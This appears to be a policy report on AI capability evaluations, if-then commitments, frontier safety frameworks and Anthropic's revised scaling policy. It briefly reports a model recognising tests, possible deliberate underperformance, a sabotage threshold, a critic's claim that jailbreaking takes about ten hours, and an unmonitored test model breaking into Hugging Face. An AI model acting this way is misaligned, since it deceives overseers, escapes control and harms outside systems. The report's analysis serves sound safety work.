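OpenAI has compared test results with everyday use. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) covers how agents perform on work that its own researchers give them. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks in the two-to-four-hour range without human help. Results varied widely by task. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model.

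Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do. He calculates that at 80% reliability, the time horizon implied by benchmarks is 33 times the one OpenAI finds in its own work and 41 times the one at Google. The comparison is rough because he converted scores on Epoch's index into METR's units instead of using direct measurements, but the conversion alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

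The horizon a safety case should use depends on the harm. A cyberattack is more like a benchmark task, with quick feedback and easy retries, while secretly steering a company's research over several months is more like OpenAI's internal work, with vague goals and late feedback. A developer could reasonably use the longer horizon for cyberattacks and the shorter one for secret steering without taking a side on whether the model reasons.

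An elicitation gap is ability that a model has but testers failed to bring out. AISI's higher token limits and the code tool in Koplow and colleagues' experiment both narrowed it. Spending can matter as much as technique. Udinmwen reports that leading AI researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents, far more than the cost of one of AISI's cyber runs. Testers can shrink the gap but can't prove that they have closed it, because someone may find a better method later. Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses this problem in OpenAI's newest models.

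### Two tests of research judgment

Two tests from 2026 seem to give conflicting results on whether AI has good judgment in research. The best model in one test beat human experts, while the best model in the other did little better than a coin toss.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) aims to separate judgment from coding skill. Each model chose the experiments for a research problem, while a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code and reported the results. Each attempt ended after 40 hours of computing on one H100, a specialised AI chip, or after 120 hours of elapsed time. The eight problems were new and private. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same limits and coding model, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the baseline.

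The score measures how efficiently a model uses its experiments. If the best expert needs 20 hours of computing to reach a result that a model reaches in 10, the model scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt as the experts did. Since December 2025 the best models' scores have doubled about every three months. But Jaffe and Sherburn found no acceleration when they measured only the quality of the final result. That measure has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023.

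Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, initially agreeing with one another only 53% of the time, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals on which a researcher was highly confident and the scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate that another researcher would agree with 77% of those choices. Claude Fable 5, the best model, agreed with 60%, give or take about 10 points, and most models were close to chance.

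Elicitation matters here too, since Fable 5 scored only 48% at its lowest reasoning effort. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, which would leave it with about 4 right out of the other 18. Baig and colleagues suspect that when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how closely each one follows it.

The tests differ mainly in what counts as a right answer. TasteVal compares a model's choices with what happened in the experiments, while TASTE compares them with what experts preferred. A model that noticed something the experts had missed would score higher on TasteVal and lower on TASTE. TasteVal also lets the model learn from each experiment and recover from a bad first idea, whereas TASTE gives it one guess about work nobody has done yet. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that they chose problems with quick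 feedback and results that are easy to check.

Both results can be right, and they matter for different risks. If a developer worries that AI will speed up the creation of more powerful AI, TasteVal is the more relevant test, at least for the part of that work that gives quick feedback. If a developer wants to use a deference argument and rely on an AI adviser's judgment that a system is safe, TASTE is closer to the task, and an adviser that agrees with experts 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, is of little use.

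### A trial in a working laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners do risky kinds of laboratory work. Earlier public studies of hands-on work were mostly small or short, so developers who chose safeguards for biology before this trial had little such evidence.

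The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Its 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Everyone had up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions to attempt five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants got goals but no instructions. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

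The main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a type that researchers use to carry genes into cells. In the table, a ratio above 1 favours the group with AI.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
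| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Growing cells, participants who completed the programme | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |
| A typical task, estimated from all the data | | | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

P is the probability of a difference at least this large in AI's favour if AI actually made no difference.

The trial's lack of a significant difference does not show that AI had no effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the actual rates were far lower. With so few people finishing, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

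The estimate in the last row is more informative, although the researchers chose that analysis after the trial. It suggests that AI probably helped modestly and probably didn't raise the success rate on a typical task by more than a factor of 2.6. The group with AI also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. AI seems to have helped people start and make progress more than it helped them finish.

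Both views can explain why models that do so well on biology tests gave so little help. The pattern-matching explanation is that the tests overstated the models' ability, and the models did often suggest wrong sequences and materials in the DNA task. The reasoning explanation is that beginners did not get all the help the models could give. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for it to analyse. But people who used AI more did no better at growing cells, which counts against the idea that they just needed to use it more. Hong and colleagues think both explanations may be partly right.

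Whichever of these explanations is right, a developer can conclude that the models of mid-2025 probably gave beginners modest help at most over eight weeks. This conclusion does not extend to experts, who can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions, or to a whole project, because the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

The trial is also weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Most of it used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, about two weeks before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes that model as highly capable on biology benchmarks but not distinctly better than its recent predecessors. That finding can't replace a new trial, because the main lesson of the first one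 is that benchmarks are a poor guide to what beginners can do in a laboratory.

Some of the obstacles probably remain with newer models. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video can show what healthy cells look like and how to handle them. A newer model is more likely to have stopped suggesting the wrong DNA sequence than to have corrected a beginner's clumsy technique. Researchers planning the next trial can also use the completion rates from this one as realistic estimates when deciding how many people to recruit or how much time to allow.

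### Programmers and other effects in use

Studies of programmers show how hard it is to keep this kind of evidence up to date. In a 2025 trial, METR compared how long experienced developers took to complete tasks with and without AI. Early-2025 models slowed them down by 19%, according to *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*, even though models had been improving exponentially on METR's own software tasks for years.

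In a February progress report, METR (2026) described two problems that made the trial hard to repeat. Developers had started to hold back work that they expected AI to speed up, and a trial that leaves out the tasks that benefit most will understate the benefit. Many developers also now run several AI agents on different tasks at once, so the time each task takes is no longer a good measure of how much they get done. METR is changing the design and looking at alternatives, such as automated analysis of what coding agents did.

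A trial needs people who are willing to work without the model, and they become harder to find as the model becomes more useful. Records of ordinary work avoid this problem. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, probably because review, testing and decisions about what to build did not speed up as much as coding. Misuse may be limited in the same way, because someone who gets a perfect laboratory protocol from a model still has to obtain the materials and carry it out.

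People can accept the 30% figure whatever they think about reasoning, but they may still disagree about causes. Programmers who adopt AI early may differ from those who don't, and the tools keep changing while researchers collect data. Evidence from inside a company can be richer but still ambiguous. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the confidential evidence it saw had several plausible readings, and surveys of staff are open to similar doubts.

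Observed effects are also of little use for rare disasters, because a developer can't wait for one to happen, and a record without one is weak evidence of safety. If the risk of a catastrophe were 26% a year, there would still be a 5% chance of ten years without one (0.74¹⁰). Ten safe years would therefore rule out only risks above about 26% a year, at the usual 95% confidence. Buhl and colleagues' account of safety cases gives a risk below one in ten million as an example objective.

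## Can if-then commitments settle in advance what people disagree about now?

The best evaluations are slow, and a model may be out of date before the results arrive. Another approach is for both sides to leave the dispute about capability open and agree on what a developer should do if one of them turns out to be right. An if-then commitment is a public promise, made in advance, that if a model shows capability X, safeguards Y will be in place.

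Karnofsky (2024) makes the fullest case for the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research organisation. In his version, a developer must delay releasing a model, and if necessary stop developing it, until the safeguards are ready. When he wrote, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published policies along these lines, and sixteen companies had said they would adopt something similar.

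Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023. He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and later led the rewriting of its policy, so one of the idea's main advocates is also a main source on its problems.

### A tripwire for chemical and biological weapons

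Karnofsky calls the capability that triggers the promise a tripwire. His main example is a model that could replace an expert in helping a novice make a chemical or biological weapon. Few people know how to make one, and even fewer of those people want to. An expert might be able to guide a novice remotely by exchanging pictures and video, and the model would give the same help to anyone who could use it.

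The tripwire is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that they have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. As a guide, Karnofsky suggests a chance of more than 10% for someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise.

Once a model has this ability, the developer may release it only in a form that reliably keeps even a determined person from getting the advice. The developer must also store the weights where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can't do both should not release the model or even keep it. In practice, this probably means pausing development when tests first suggest the tripwire is near.

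Nobody can run the experiment that would settle whether a model has crossed the line, since the participants would have to make and release real weapons. Karnofsky lists three substitutes, starting with the most informative and most expensive:

- **A laboratory trial.** Novices attempt harmless tasks that are as difficult as the hardest steps in making a weapon.
- **A human stand-in.** An expert plays the part of a future model and advises novices by chat. This shows where advice helps most, and testers can turn the conversations into quick questions for real models.
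- **Question sets.** Testers ask the model about chemistry and biology. A model that does badly on these probably can't manage the much harder job of advising a novice.

The trial by Hong and colleagues is of the first kind, and it shows how hard it is to compare a result with a threshold set in advance. Only 4 of the 77 people with access to AI completed all three core tasks, so the 95% interval for their success rate runs from about 2% to 13%, and the true rate could be above or below Karnofsky's 10%. The comparison is also inexact because the participants had less time than Karnofsky's novice but an easier project. And since the group without AI did slightly better, the trial provides no evidence that AI caused the successes.

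Karnofsky expects tests to err in both directions. He recommends serious elicitation so that tests don't miss a real capability, and keeping the questions off the public web so that a model can't pass from memory. He also suggests a buffer, so that safeguards are required once a model appears from its test results to be fairly close to the tripwire, before it has clearly crossed it.

A red team, perhaps from outside the company, checks the safeguards by trying to get dangerous help from the model, and approves the model for release only if the attempt fails. So the promise still depends on a claim about inability, this time that attackers can't get past the safeguards.

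### Why sceptics and worriers might make the same bargain

Karnofsky presents an if-then commitment as a compromise between people who think the capability it covers could arrive at any moment and people who think it is very far off, if it ever comes. The first group expects the commitment to bring important safeguards soon, while the second expects it to require little more than some tests.

A small calculation shows when this works. Let p be the probability, in one person's opinion, that a model has the capability. Let B be the harm that safeguards would prevent if it does, M the cost of the safeguards, and c the cost of testing. The test misses a real capability with probability m and raises a false alarm with probability q. For that person, the promise is worth

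V = p(1 − m)(B − M) − (1 − p)qM − c

compared with doing nothing. The first term is the gain from catching a real danger, and the second is the cost of safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary.

As an invented example, let B be 100, M be 20 and c be 1. The sceptic puts p at 2% and the worrier at 50%. The poor test in the last row misses 40% of real capabilities and raises a false alarm for 30% of harmless models.

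| Policy | Value to the sceptic | Value to the worrier |
|---|---|---|
| No tests or safeguards | 0 | 0 |
| Safeguards from the start | −18 | 30 |
| If-then commitment with a perfect test | 0.6 | 39 |
| If-then commitment with a poor test | −5.9 | 20 |

With a perfect test, both people prefer the if-then commitment to the alternatives, even though they still disagree just as much about how likely the danger is. With the poor test, their views about the model are the same, but neither prefers the commitment any more. The sceptic would rather do nothing, and the worrier would rather have safeguards from the start.

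They also fear different errors. People with the pattern-matching view expect false alarms, while people with the reasoning view expect missed capabilities. Karnofsky's buffer reduces missed capabilities but causes more false alarms, so it worsens the problem that people with the pattern-matching view already expect.

The table assumes that the developer will keep its promise. If the worrier thinks there is only a 50% chance that it will, the value of the promise with a perfect test drops from 39 to 19, and safeguards from the start look better again.

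### Do shared triggers exist?

The bargain therefore needs a trigger that both sides accept, a reliable way to measure it, a response the developer can carry out, and a promise the developer will keep. A second paper by Karnofsky, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), deals mainly with the trigger.

He looks for capabilities that might arrive fairly soon and could plausibly do enormous damage, for example by creating a substantial chance of a catastrophe costing society more than $10 billion. The safeguards should also be hard to put in place, because a developer can adopt an easy one as soon as the risk seems at all plausible. Large-scale fraud may not qualify, since early cases could lead banks to improve their defences before the losses became too great.

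This leaves six candidates. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for help to a non-expert and one for help to a moderately resourced state. Another two concern cyberattacks, one concerns much cheaper persuasion, and one concerns the automation of AI research.

Someone who doubts that a model will ever guide a beginner through building a weapon can still easily accept triggers like these, because they can agree that such a model would be dangerous. Agreeing on whether a particular model has met a trigger is harder. Karnofsky points out that developers' policies used phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance", which people can interpret in many ways.

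Forecasters have the same difficulty with milestones. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel and the AI Futures Project define their milestones so differently that the same model could meet one group's and not the other's. People still argue about how much of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was the model's work, even though the proof was about as checkable as an event can be. A good tripwire would have to state both the result that counts and how much human help is allowed.

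Karnofsky's best answer to the measurement problem is the limit eval, the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice within about a year. For the weapons tripwire, a model might have to guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still not be dangerous in the real world, but no practical test could then show whether it was. Karnofsky therefore argues that the developer should act as though there is a strong possibility that the model has the capability.

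This is a good rule for people who disagree, because they can decide before the test how to treat any remaining doubt. Makers of cheaper tests can also aim for ones where failure is strong evidence that a model would fail the limit eval too. But limit evals are slow and expensive, which turned out to matter a great deal in biology.

### How Anthropic withdrew its promise

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force that year, still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

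The promise always had an escape clause. Williams and Freund trace its history in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, was much broader and let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

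Karnofsky recommended escape clauses in his 2024 paper so that careful developers would not fall behind careless ones. The clauses also make a promise harder to rely on, because outsiders can't easily predict when a developer will decide that a rival's actions justify using them.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The table gives three of the capability thresholds.

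| What the AI can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep its existing filters, access controls and security, or improve on them | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
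| Significantly help expert teams make new weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Extend protections of at least the same strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on specific threats | Make the same kind of argument for well-resourced attackers, which probably requires security against state-level theft |
| Carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe substantially more likely | Report on the models' abilities and behaviour, the monitoring, and the level of risk | Make a strong argument that the models will not do this |

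The "strong argument" in the right-hand column is essentially a safety case. Anthropic still recommends if-then rules based on safety cases, but it no longer promises to follow them unilaterally for the more dangerous capabilities.

The company has replaced the old promise with a published roadmap of safety goals, and it grades its own progress. It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which covers some unreleased models and explains why it is going ahead. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in use.

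In version 3.0, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up research in fields such as AI. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, every competitor at that level can already show that its own risks are contained. A delay in either situation would weaken Anthropic's competitive position relatively little. The company makes no firm promise for the more likely situation, a close race in which some competitors are careless.

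### The grey zone

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) gives the most detailed defence of the change and stresses that the views are his own. His most important reason is what he calls the "grey zone", which a developer enters when it can no longer make a good case that the risk is low, and leaves only when it can convince a wide range of people that the risk is high. He expects developers to be in it for a long time.

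His example is biology. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards because it could no longer show that the risk was low enough. More than nine months later, after a large effort that included a randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic (2026) explains that its models now pass most of the quick tests, so those tests no longer offer reassurance. A laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and by the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available.

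In the original plan, crossing a threshold was supposed to make the company strengthen its own safeguards and give governments and competitors a reason to act. In biology it did only the first. Karnofsky now thinks that a company that paused alone in the grey zone would seem to be "crying wolf", while its competitors carried on and perhaps found it easier to raise money and recruit staff.

In a safety case, the grey zone is roughly the middle range of test scores, where the two views of capability lead to opposite verdicts. A tripwire can settle who has to act when a model is in that range, but it doesn't make the evidence clearer to people who never agreed to it, including most of the governments and competitors that Anthropic hoped to persuade.

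Karnofsky's second reason concerns honesty. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down if it found that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds, which he thought could be extremely damaging to the company and of little benefit to the public. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant capabilities or that the safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

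Karnofsky was defending a change he had sought for a year, but this part of his account is credible because it is awkward for his employer. But it doesn't necessarily support his remedy. If a heavy penalty puts pressure on the people who judge the models, a company can reduce the penalty or have someone else judge the models. Karnofsky favours outside review, but he considers it experimental and says reviewers with enough expertise and no ties to Anthropic are hard to find. Version 3.0 requires outside review only when a report covers an extremely capable model and leaves out important information.

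He also argues that the later promises were impossible to keep in time. The next level of safeguards would probably have required protecting the model weights from state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to have that security ready without pausing, potentially for years. The research organisation RAND, which wrote the security standards that several developers use, describes their highest level as "currently not possible".

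An achievable promise had worked better. To meet its earlier biology standard, Anthropic developed classifiers, which are separate models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Many teams had to cooperate to deploy them, and Karnofsky believes this would not have happened without something very much like the policy. The urgency disappeared when the company turned to the next level, where staff could either try long shots or make gradual improvements and hope the deadline was far away. He concludes that a commitment motivates people best when it is "ambitious but achievable".

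Both problems affect the bargain between sceptics and worriers. A safeguard that requires a pause of several years makes M very large. If competitors keep going, one company's pause prevents only part of the harm, which makes B smaller. If B falls from 100 to 15 while M stays at 20, the promise is worth −6 even to someone who is certain that the model has the capability and trusts the test completely. This is the core of Anthropic's argument that it can't solve the problem alone, and it applies whichever view of capability is right.

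The argument depends on how competitors would react, which nobody knows. Karnofsky thinks some companies close to the frontier would treat a pause as an opportunity. Others may be more willing to slow down if the leader does first. A developer that has already given up the promise will find it harder to learn whether they would.

### What critics say Anthropic lost

The most obvious loss is trust. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, one critic says Anthropic employees told them more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and also said they were ready to pause if they could not protect the models from state-backed hackers. The critic had argued at the time that this was unachievable, and says nearly everyone they spoke to at Anthropic dismissed the objection. They call the new policy "a meaningful breaking of a promise", though they accept that the text always allowed revisions.

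This is one person's recollection, but Karnofsky concedes much of it. He writes that it was easy to get the impression of a binding promise to pause, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". Anyone who accepted the policy as a reason to push less hard for regulation got a weaker commitment than they expected.

The same critic disputes the main success that Karnofsky claims. They estimate that about ten hours of work would jailbreak basically any model, which would be a minor inconvenience to someone spending months on a weapon. The critic admits thinking about the question for only about five hours, so the estimate is weak evidence. But they make the right comparison, between the time an attacker loses to the safeguard and the length of the whole project.

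Incentives may also be weaker under the new policy. Williams and Freund argue that releasing a model in breach of a clear promise would have attracted public criticism and possibly attention from regulators. A Risk Report that calls the danger unacceptable and still defends the release probably won't cause the same reaction. Karnofsky replies that embarrassment, annoyed managers and poor performance reviews are still strong reasons to meet a public goal, though he accepts that the threat of having to stop training was stronger. Only experience with the new policy can show how much difference this makes.

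Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic published its first policy, many of which are modelled on that policy. Those companies could now follow Anthropic in dropping their promises to pause, but without publishing anything like its roadmap or Risk Reports. Karnofsky hopes that public comparison of the reports will push companies to improve them, but he acknowledges that the policy doesn't force a company to write a good one.

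Critics can also charge that Anthropic let models cross tripwires without the promised response well before version 3.0, and the company's own list of changes gives this some support. In October 2024 it replaced an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, based on a model's ability to copy itself and operate independently, with a "checkpoint". Reaching the checkpoint leads to more testing and faster preparation of the stronger safeguards, but no longer automatically requires them. Version 3.0 removed a threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, along with the duty to explain how the company had made the resulting risks acceptable. It also dropped the earlier policy's references to cyber operations, and Williams and Freund found no explanation for this.

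None of these changes proves that Anthropic ignored a model that had crossed a line. The company said in 2024 that the self-copying abilities it had first described did not call for the stronger safeguards, and a guess made in 2023 ought to change as people learn more. But when a developer can rewrite a trigger on its own, outsiders have trouble telling whether it is correcting a mistake or making an excuse to avoid the safeguards.

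The evidence on whether Anthropic responds in time is mixed. The company strengthened its biology safeguards in 2025 without waiting for proof of danger. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing in which Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that models had already crossed that threshold in July, nearly four months before the filing.

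Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. They see three options that Anthropic had. It could have kept the promise and paused when necessary, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to play down how much its own models added to the danger. Or it could have openly dropped the promise and added other measures. They prefer the last option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise that nobody will follow.

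That judgement depends on their belief that Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway. They also think it could have promised more, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. Commitments like these would suit people who disagree about capability, since a sceptic loses little by accepting them. Williams and Freund also argue that if only collective action can keep the risk low, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

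### A pause without a promise

Anthropic soon partly reversed this change. In April 2026 it added that it might pause in situations the policy does not list, and the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* says the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. This wording leaves the decision entirely to Anthropic.

In November Anthropic used that freedom to delay its next model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), which quotes TechCrunch. It also stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports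 that chief executive Dario Amodei said he could extend the training delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes the company's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral. He still considers a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but he wants developers to slow down and proposes legislation to require it.

The delay is evidence against the fear that a company without a binding promise will never slow down. It may also have hurt Anthropic less than Karnofsky's argument would suggest. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, although a rise after a delay of a few weeks is weak evidence of how investors would react to a delay of several years. The announcement came during growing criticism from the AI safety community,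 so outside pressure may still have some effect on a company that has given up its promise.

But nobody outside Anthropic could have relied on the delay or predicted its length. It depended on how a few executives judged their own models and safeguards, and an if-then commitment is supposed to protect people who don't share that judgement.

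## How do capability-triggered policies act when danger cannot be ruled out?

A capability-triggered policy is a rule that a developer sets for itself, linking capability thresholds to safeguards. The developer interprets and applies the rule, and may revise it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published policies on severe risks. Nine of them set capability thresholds, and eight state conditions under which they would stop developing a model.

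A capability-triggered policy is easy to apply to a model that is clearly harmless or clearly dangerous. But when nobody can tell whether a model has crossed the capability threshold, the outcome depends on who has to prove what.

### From a test score to a safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a fairly typical process. A model reaches the company's lower threshold for biology, called "High", if it can give novices meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs automated tests. For each test, it sets in advance a score that it will treat as a sign that the model may have reached the threshold. The biology tests cover five stages, from the first idea for a weapon to its release.

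The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can find that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for slower studies such as laboratory trials. It also reviews the safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

Companies schedule their tests differently. OpenAI tests any release that could plausibly reach a threshold its existing safeguards don't cover. Google DeepMind fully assesses a new frontier model before its first outside release, and repeats the assessment for later versions only if they are materially more capable. Besides its regular Risk Reports, Anthropic publishes an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It also publishes one within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of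 sabotage or runaway AI research.

A company also needs a margin below the threshold, because a model may improve before the next test and testers may not have brought out its full ability. Anthropic's first policy measured this margin in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. The policy set a warning level a factor of six below the threshold, and Anthropic planned to test again whenever effective compute had grown fourfold. A model just short of the warning level could therefore grow fourfold before its next test, leaving only a factor of 1.5 to cover abilities the testers had failed to bring out.

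Anthropic dropped the numerical margin in October 2024 because it thought the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the margin should be. It also admitted that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish the margin. Some of its tests left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

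Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "alert thresholds", which should give warning before a model can reach a critical level between two full assessments. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or adjust the threshold. It may also adjust the threshold if a model sets off an alert but closer study finds the model is still far from the critical level. This is a reasonable way to correct a badly placed threshold, but a company under pressure could make such an adjustment after every alert.

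### Two ways to assign the burden of proof

A rule-in trigger requires safeguards once someone has shown that the model has the dangerous capability. A rule-out trigger requires them unless the developer can show that the capability is absent.

For a given test score, let L be the lowest real ability that informed people find credible, and U the highest. If the threshold is T, then

- a rule-in trigger acts when L ≥ T
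- a rule-out trigger acts when U ≥ T

In the earlier invented example, the threshold was 60. Someone with the pattern-matching view subtracted 20 points from any score, which gives L, and someone with the reasoning view added 25, which gives U. The rule-in trigger therefore acts from a score of 80, where L reaches 60, and the rule-out trigger acts from 35, where U reaches 60.

| Test score | Rule-in trigger | Rule-out trigger | If the pattern-matching view is right | If the reasoning view is right |
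|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 35 | No safeguards | No safeguards | Both rules are correct | Both rules are correct |
| 35 to 79 | No safeguards | Safeguards | The rule-out trigger gives a false alarm | The rule-in trigger misses a real danger |
| 80 or more | Safeguards | Safeguards | Both rules are correct | Both rules are correct |

The gap between the two rules equals the size of the disagreement, U − L, which is 45 points here. Better evidence narrows it. Until that evidence exists, a company that chooses a rule also chooses which view of capability to act on, even if nobody there has said so.

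The two triggers also give developers different incentives to test well. Under a rule-in trigger, a developer that tests badly finds no dangerous capability and may carry on, whereas under a rule-out trigger, poor tests should count against the developer because they can't show that a capability is absent. But the rule-out incentive works only if whoever judges the tests is willing to reject poor ones, and in a capability-triggered policy the judge is usually the developer.

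An incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 showed the weakness of rule-in triggers. During testing, one of the company's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model. According to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. The company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, so the safeguard depended on the same mistaken judgement about capability.

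A rule-out trigger would probably have put monitoring in place, but it can't ensure that a safeguard works. If models rely on pattern matching, turning on refusals early provides little assurance unless someone has tested them on unfamiliar wording.

### What the three companies require

The table compares how OpenAI's framework (April 2025), Google DeepMind's version 3.1 (April 2026) and Anthropic's version 3.4 (July 2026) apply to biology.

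| Company | What triggers safeguards | What the company must show | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A judgement, based on tests and other evidence, that the model has reached the threshold | That safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk before release | OpenAI's leadership, on the committee's advice |
| Google DeepMind | An assessment that the model has reached a tracked or critical level | That the remaining risk is acceptable, with a safety case at the critical level | An internal body that the framework does not name |
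| Anthropic | For known weapons, nothing further, because the safeguards stay on. For new weapons, a judgement that the model can replace rare experts | Its reasoning on whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the risk is justified | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |

OpenAI's written policy uses a rule-in trigger but allows for more caution. If the automated tests stay below their warning scores, the committee may conclude that the model lacks the capability. But OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do. If a model may be underperforming on purpose, testers can use a conservative upper bound instead, as they would under a rule-out trigger. OpenAI also starts work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding.

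Google DeepMind's biology rule is closer to a pure rule-in trigger, with the alert as an early warning. Google DeepMind treats the risk from a model that has not reached a tracked or critical level as acceptable because, it says, such a model "should not possess the capabilities" to contribute much to serious harm. This is an inability argument, so its strength depends on the quality of the tests behind it.

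Anthropic had the clearest rule-out trigger of the three. From October 2024, its policy required an affirmative case that each model was far enough from the thresholds. The current version calls for a strong argument about risk, and Anthropic says it can't yet specify which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a line. Because developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument, Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must make one and whether it is good enough. For now, Anthropic's own executives decide. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve if the case depends heavily on rivals' models being dangerous anyway.

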